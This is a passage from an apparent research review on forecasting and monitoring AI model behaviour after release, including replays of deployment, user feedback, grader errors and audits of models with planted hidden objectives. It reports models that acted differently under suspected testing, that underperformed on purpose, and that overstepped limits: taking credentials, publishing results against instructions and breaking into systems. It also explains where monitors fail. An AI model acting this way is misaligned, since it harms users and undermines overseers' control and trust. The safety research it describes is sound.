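These figures measure how well the model can detect a test when asked, so they don't show that it noticed the test while working on it. A separate monitor of GPT-5.2's reasoning found explicit statements about being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.018% of production conversations. A model might also suspect a test without writing this down, so the true rate of suspicion could lie anywhere between the rate in its written reasoning and the rate at which it can detect tests when asked.

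A test result can be informative even when the model recognises the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a task itself can make a model suspicious. If the same task occurs in deployment, the model should be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents its behaviour. Cues that appear only in tests are the serious problem, because behaviour that depends on them will change after release.

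### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it. The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often a model took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. A model that is good at spotting tests might therefore behave the same way whether or not it spots one.

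Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study a broader habit that they call metagaming. A model metagames when it reasons about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored, beyond the information given in the scenario. It can do this without believing that it is in a test. For example, a model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it is certain that the user is real.

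Researchers followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

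More metagaming did not consistently come with better or worse behaviour. In one test, a model privately answers a survey and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. During training, o3 thought about oversight more and more, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

The results vary just as much between o3 late in this training and the version that OpenAI released. In a test that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct, here deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

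Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not yet know whether the model improved on falsified records because its motives were better or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The same doubt applies to deployment simulation. GPT-5.2 mentioned tests and oversight about as rarely in simulated conversations as in real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, but the model may still have recognised it as a test without saying so.

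Metagaming also occurs in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. If a model behaves well with real users only because it expects someone to be watching, a replay will probably reproduce the good behaviour without revealing the reason.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat, because it may include hundreds of tool calls that read or modify files, databases and websites, which will have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

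Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and chose which was real. It picked the simulated ending as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined both the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the result may not carry over to other models and tasks.

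OpenAI later used the method on a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Although Astra did better overall, the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

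These replays looked less like real use than the earlier ones. The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. Evaluation awareness appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of replayed tasks and in Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative because several models had produced the original sessions. It also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated work. But Astra's rate of evaluation awareness was more than twelve times that of the original sessions, which is a good reason not to assume that the near-perfect match for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat applies to newer models using tools. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain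 its advantage.

Even a perfect simulation might not remove all of this suspicion. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes make models wonder whether they are being tested, in real sessions as well as simulated ones.

Companies that build on other firms' models also find it hard to test tool use realistically before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer service agents before changing them. Its engineers can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and they have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration this way. The agent chooses which tools to use, but the tools return invented data in the right format. Engineers can therefore check whether the agent requests a refund correctly, but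 not whether the real refund system would then work.

Another simplification is that OpenAI's method generates only one reply. The next message in the record answers what the old model wrote, so it may make no sense after the new model's reply. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) explains that a recorded session does not determine what the user would have said to a different agent. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) partly addresses this by having a language model play the user, based on what the real person wanted and objected to. But its simulated user asks only for what the real person asked for, even if the new agent's work would have given that person other ideas. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That may hold for the 20 behaviours they tracked but not for harms that build up over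 a long conversation.

### Rare failures and new uses

Like any behavioural test, a replay can miss rare behaviours. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. By the rule of three, even a million replies with no failures could not rule out a failure rate as high as 3 per million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes estimating how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular question by oversampling likely failures and correcting for the imbalance. Kim and colleagues used a similar method with maths problems. OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for the most serious risks.

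A new version can also attract requests that are rare in the old conversations. The four releases in the study were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

People's use of ChatGPT shifts from week to week, even without a new release. The prevalence of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get a broad mix of conversations, but now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

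A replay can miss faults that lie outside the model. The routing error that sent Claude users' requests to the wrong servers would not have appeared in a replay that bypassed the company's routing system. A replay would also miss the Claude Code bug that began after an idle hour, unless the simulation reproduced the wait. It would have been more likely to catch the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which showed in ordinary conversation, but only if the audit or a grader had recognised flattery as a fault.

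The check after release has the same weakness because it uses the same graders. If a grader never detects a certain kind of deception, the measured rate will be zero both in the replay and in real use, and the forecast will look perfect. Some of OpenAI's graders depend on the model's written reasoning revealing its intentions, so they will become less reliable if future models' reasoning reveals less.

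### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Only the developer has a large record of recent conversations with its own model, and even OpenAI could not use all of its record. The ChatGPT study included only people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and API customers. The forecasts may be wrong for the excluded users and conversations, and outside researchers cannot check the forecasts against the original data.

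In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public alternative containing a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use.

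The old WildChat conversations predicted real rates better than one might expect, with a correlation of 0.65 and 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11. Replaying them also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the users, writing in 2023, could not have been responding to that fault. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are good enough for a rough comparison but would be a weak basis for blocking a release.

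Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, the grader has less evidence of whether a model was uncertain about an answer it stated confidently.

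WildChat's main weakness is that it contains little of the work people now give to agents. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours.

Public chat logs also let researchers compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking look for anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, the replay and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high,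 but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as poor instruction following. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but this does little to rule out such a bias, since both graders could share it.

An outside group can repeat the WildChat test on any public model, but to make a forecast before release, it would need access from the developer to the unreleased model.

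## Monitoring a system in use

After release, a developer can measure how a model behaves with real users instead of forecasting it. The developer can watch users' ratings and reports, look for changes in how people use the product, run graders over a sample of conversations, and regularly send fixed test questions to its production servers. Most of these signals are only indirect evidence of whether the answers were good. Graders examine the answers themselves, but they make mistakes.

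### Who leaves feedback

Users rarely rate answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied an AI coding assistant that Google engineers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. Nam and colleagues think people have too little reason to interrupt their work to rate an answer.

Users who leave ratings are not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, while the corrected estimate was 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, since 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.17 × 9.5) ≈ 0.34. The 83% comes from an earlier publication describing the same method, so it is not an independent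 check.

Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan tested it on a public dataset to which they had added simulated, biased ratings. Its estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average of the ratings. But this accuracy required a rough estimate of how often thumbs-up clicks arrive and how far thumbs-down clicks outnumber them. Without that estimate, the errors were 22 to 33 points, because a bad product can produce the same ratings as a good one whose unhappy users are keener to rate it.

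Biased ratings can still reveal a change in quality. If true quality in the first example fell from 83% to 80% and people's rating habits stayed the same, the share of positive ratings would fall from 34% to about 30%. But a more prominent thumbs-down button might cause the same drop.

People also react in the conversation itself. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users' later messages often contain negative feedback and rarely contain praise. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the tone of each follow-up message. The model labelled about 7% of all turns negative and about 1% positive, which together gave 13 times as many signals as the rating buttons. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of a hand-checked sample. Developers whose messages were more positive were slightly more likely to use the tool again in the following weeks, but the correlation was only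 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation.

Usage patterns are harder to interpret. In the same data, conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns and neutral ones about 4, so a company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest could be counting frustration as success.

### Harmful answers that users like

People report an answer only if they realise something is wrong with it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists verifiability among four barriers to useful feedback, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a contract often cannot check the reply. The harm may also come after the person has closed the conversation, and some harmful answers are pleasant to read.

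Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to believe false things or to let the model make their moral judgements or personal decisions. They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on the model's advice in ways that did not fit their own values. These users often expressed regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The ratings therefore seem to reflect the harm that users recognised.

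This evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also say their count of actual harm is probably too low, because someone who follows bad advice may never come back to say so.

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and a "hard-sycophantic" version to agree with the user. A baseline version had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%. Almost 400 people then each used one of these versions, or a milder sycophantic one, to discuss public policy or improve an email.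 They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than every other version.

The participants were not asking the factual questions, so most of them never saw the other versions give in on a matter of fact. They may have been reacting to the most accurate version's manner, and their emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Still, a company that monitored only satisfaction would have preferred any of the other versions to that one.

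Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens.

### A fault in 0.8% of requests

Even when users do notice a fault, their complaints can disappear in an average. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, and raises the complaint rate on those requests from 1% to 5%. The overall complaint rate becomes

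0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.032%.

The affected users complain five times as often, but the overall complaint rate rises by only about 0.03 percentage points. The ordinary difference between a Monday and a Sunday could easily hide that. By the formula given earlier for A/B tests, reliably detecting the rise would take about 1.5 million requests from before the fault and as many from after it.

If engineers can separate the faulty servers from the others, they are comparing rates of 5% and 1%, and about 300 requests from each group are enough to detect the difference. The faulty servers would receive that many by the time the whole service had handled about 37,500 requests. Developers therefore need to split their results by server, software version and type of use.

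Splitting the data also creates false alarms. Twenty groups of servers, five versions and ten types of use make 1,000 combinations. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of them would look abnormal at every check even if nothing was wrong. A stricter threshold removes most of these alarms, but the developer then needs more data to detect a real fault.

Risk varies widely with the type of use. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, the most common use. Suppose relationships make up 5% of all conversations. An update that doubled the risk in those conversations would raise the overall rate by about 0.4 percentage points. But if the model stayed the same and relationship conversations grew from 5% to 10% of use, replacing software conversations, the overall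 rate would still rise by at least 0.35 points. An engineer who saw only the overall rate could not tell whether the model or its use had changed.

Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem with real data. Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics does not fully explain the increase. New models may have contributed, but so may a change in who left ratings or a growing willingness to confide in a chatbot. People may also leave fewer ratings about simple mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make risky conversations a larger share of those rated.

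Fixed test questions avoid this uncertainty because they stay the same when users change. They also contain no private user data. Anthropic chose to run quality tests continuously on its production systems after the routing error. But if test questions take the same route as users' requests, only 0.8% will reach the faulty servers, and engineers would have to send about 373 for a 95% chance that at least one does. Sending questions directly to every server is faster, but it bypasses the routing, so it cannot reveal a routing error. Fixed questions also miss any faults they don't trigger.

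### Thirty-five cases in 100,000 conversations

A grader can examine conversations that users were happy with, but it is much less useful when the behaviour is rare. Williams and colleagues, for example, found calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of 100,000 conversations, a grader that catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will produce about 1,000 false flags and 35 correct ones.

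| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 1,000 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 98,965 | 98,965 |

Only 35 of the 1,035 flags, or about 3%, are correct. Doctors have the same difficulty when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes this comparison. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in these estimates because a grader strict enough to avoid them would miss too many people in danger.

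False alarms also hide trends. If the behaviour became twice as common, the number of flags would rise from 1,035 to 1,070, or about 3%. The team could subtract the 1,000 false alarms it expects, but it would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were 1.03% instead of 1%, the subtraction would leave about 65 apparent cases instead of 35.

A second check on the flagged conversations removes most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. Another grader with the same 1% false-alarm rate would leave about 10 false alarms and all 35 real cases, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two graders may share weaknesses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A second grader that also mistook fantasy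 combat for real violence would not remove the false alarms about the game.

Finding out how many cases a grader misses is even harder. If the grader in the example missed all 35, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would contain about one of them on average. Developers therefore tend to test graders on collections with many known cases, which shows little about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has collected. The correct label can also be uncertain. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to people in distress were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

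The search is easier if it starts with the conversations most likely to contain a problem. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted more of a user's data than intended. Users did not seem to have noticed some of the problems.

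The method needs no list of faults in advance, but it catches only some violations. If the user's mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would make up only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18% of all conversations with violations. Flattery would be especially easy to miss, since it usually improves the user's mood.

### A model that worked for hours

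Monitoring is also difficult when an agent works alone for hours, because every step can look acceptable even when the run as a whole is not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a general-purpose model built to work for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, the model did things that the existing evaluations had not caught.

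In one task, the model published its results outside the company, despite instructions to share them only internally. In another, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI paused access.

Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time and either block it or ask the user to approve it. OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting round a limit. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations. Its models had been worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better.

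Judging whole runs can also reduce false alarms. If a check on single actions wrongly stopped 0.1% of them, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39% of harmless runs of 500 actions. A monitor that evaluates the whole run can use the context, though it also makes mistakes. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less.

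To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way the second time. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. The low severity rating seems to depend partly on that lucky timeout.

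OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but OpenAI would probably have known about such an incident only if the monitor had detected it. The replay is also better evidence that the monitor catches failures like the known ones than that it will catch new ones.

Ordinary chats can present the same problem on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI, signs that a ChatGPT user may harm themselves or others can be spread across several messages, so a grader that reads each message separately may miss them.

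### Privacy and diagnosis

An engineer who wants to reproduce a fault needs the exact conversation in which it happened, and that conversation may contain someone's medical history or a company's plans. Anthropic's privacy rules for such conversations slowed its investigation of the 2025 server faults. Engineers can more easily look at conversations that users submit as feedback, but those come from the same unrepresentative minority who leave ratings.

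Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, is designed to show patterns in conversations without anyone reading them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts then browse the results as a map or a list of topics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

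In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Clio can also find patterns that checks on single conversations would miss. One large cluster led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. After releasing a model that could operate a computer, Anthropic also used Clio to look for risks it had not anticipated.

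The features of Clio that protect privacy also hide rare events. If Clio drops small clusters, a serious fault that affects a dozen people will never appear in its results. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it therefore turns off the minimum cluster size, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In those investigations, users' privacy depends more on access rules than on the software's design.

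Tamkin and colleagues rely on tests of these safeguards and offer no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) produces similar summaries with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the published result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. This gives much stronger protection, but it also means the summaries cannot reveal a fault that only one person encountered.

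Aggregate summaries are also better at showing that a problem exists than at explaining it. Anthropic would have learned what to look for from a cluster of complaints about Thai words in English answers, but not which server or setting was responsible. Some conversations are not available even in summary. The published Clio results leave out business customers, and Anthropic's investigations exclude some organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. If a fault affects only those customers, the developer has to rely on them to report it.

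### Limiting the harm before a rollback

Monitoring usually finds a fault only after it has affected somebody. A canary release reduces the number of people affected, mainly by limiting the harm while engineers investigate.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and a new fault causes harm in 1 of every 10,000. Engineers recognise the pattern after seeing 20 cases, then take three days to confirm it and restore the old version. If the new version gets all the traffic, the 20 cases arrive in about half an hour, and another 3,000 people are harmed during the three days. If it gets 1% of traffic, the 20 cases take two days to arrive, but only about 30 more people are harmed during the three days. The total number of people harmed falls from about 3,020 to about 50.

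This works only if the canary lasts long enough. Canaries often finish within hours, and in two hours this one would produce fewer than one case on average, so the developer would probably release the fault to everyone. Short canaries often miss rare harm, and they cannot catch harm that takes weeks to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

Limited internal use, as with OpenAI's long-running model, works like a canary with the company's own staff as the first users. It can last for weeks, and the company can examine the model's work more freely than it could with customers. But a fault that appears only when people ask for relationship advice may never show up while engineers use the model to write code.

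A rollback restores the old version but does not reverse what has already happened. Sharma and colleagues found people who had ended relationships or lost money after Claude confirmed a false belief, and most of them still held the belief. When OpenAI's model published its results, the company quickly closed the public submission, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work. If an action cannot be undone, the monitor has to stop it before it happens, and the developer has to accept that some blocked actions will be harmless.

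## Finding the cause of a failure

A rollback can end the harm before anyone knows what caused it, but engineers still need to find the cause, or the next release may contain the same fault. Suppose a chatbot starts telling customers that they have 60 days to return a product when they have 30. The error could come from an old page in its training data, a reward for answers that please people, an ambiguous line in its prompt, a search tool that returns last year's policy or a server that picks the wrong tokens. In a test question about returns, the chatbot would give the same wrong answer whatever the cause.

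Some causes are hard to guess. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate datasets, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows that models can learn accidental patterns from them. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, for example, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The paper introduces TURF, a tool that traces odd behaviour to such patterns, and demonstrates it on Tülu 3, a model with public training data.

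A failure can also have several causes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests, which gave it internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the misconfiguration would remove an opportunity for such behaviour but probably not the models' tendency towards it, since Mythos 5 misbehaved even when it was meant to have internet access.

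### Changing one part at a time

Testers can use behavioural methods to identify a cause when they control the change. Engineers rerun the failing system with one component removed or restored to its old version and keep everything else the same. Anthropic used this method to find the line in Claude Code's prompt that lowered a coding score. With the chatbot, engineers could bypass the search tool and paste the current returns policy into the conversation. If the chatbot then answers 30 days, the search tool is probably the cause. If it still answers 60, they can restore the old prompt, and then the old model.

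Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of experiment for prompt wording in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, and has a second model look for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

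In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

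An edit that changes several things at once can mislead. Deleting a paragraph of instructions, for instance, also shortens the prompt. Some behaviour also changes for no apparent reason, as when the name of a story's heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out both kinds of case before using the results as test data. They counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. A wide gap is sensible because, with 30 replies to each prompt, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10 points. But many real regressions are much smaller. By the formula given earlier for A/B tests, reliably detecting a fall in success from 50% to 47% would take about 4,300 replies from each version.

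### When removal gives the wrong answer

Testing one change at a time can fail when changes interact. Suppose an update includes a new prompt and a new search tool, and the share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 12%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Version tested | Wrong answers if the fault needs both changes | Wrong answers if either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 2% | 2% |
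| New prompt only | 2% | 12% |
| New search tool only | 2% | 12% |
| Both changes | 12% | 12% |

An engineer who adds two changes to the old version one at a time will miss a fault that needs both. If either change is enough to cause the fault, removing just one from the new version won't fix it. Testing all four combinations shows which case applies, but an update with ten changes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The flattering GPT-4o update, as OpenAI described it, resembles the first case, since each change had looked beneficial on its own.

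Faults that seldom reproduce are also hard to trace. If a fault affects 1 reply in 1,000, a batch of 30 replies will contain no failures about 97% of the time. An engineer who removes a component and then sees 30 good replies has learned almost nothing, because the same thing would probably have happened with the component in place. Collecting more replies solves this only if the test can trigger the fault, and quick tests could not trigger Claude Code's idle-session bug.

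Prompt edits also cannot show why a model responds to a trigger as it does. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations cover the model's behaviour, not its internal computation or training data. Renaming the inputs showed that Gemma relied on the names, but not which training examples caused this. A developer could test a suspected cause in training by retraining the model without it, but this is expensive for a large model. One retrained copy may also not be enough, because even a different random seed can change behaviour outside the test.

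### Searching for planted faults

To measure how well investigators find causes, researchers need failures whose causes they already know. They therefore train a fault into a model and ask people or AI agents who have not been told about the fault to find it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the species that biologists study in laboratories.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. One successful white-box method used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often label. Marks and colleagues also introduced a behavioural technique called user persona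 sampling, in which the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. This can expose knowledge that the model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant. In a later experiment by Taylor and colleagues, behavioural methods with only black-box access were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues gave the job to an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. In each run, the agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model and made ten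 guesses about its behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives success rates across all the models.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations invented by Petri | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a second model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a second model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
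| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a second model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural, but they worked only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often did not use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Steering, which adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's internal activity, worsened the results. Steered models often reported faults they did not have, and these false reports misled the agent.

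White-box tools helped with some models. When researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One of these models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With each of two behavioural tools, it found the bias in 15 runs. But after the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either type added more than 2.1 percentage points.

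Even with the best tool, the agent therefore failed in 42% of runs, despite having ten guesses. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. In one investigation, sparse autoencoders showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, because the model's fault was writing programs that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

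Later results are more favourable to white-box tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improved the honesty steering and found 83% to 91% of the planted behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Text completion with a second model's prompts had done about as well, finding 83% to 87% in the same groups. These models were the easier ones, and the paper does not report the same test on the models trained with example conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

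### When internal access adds information

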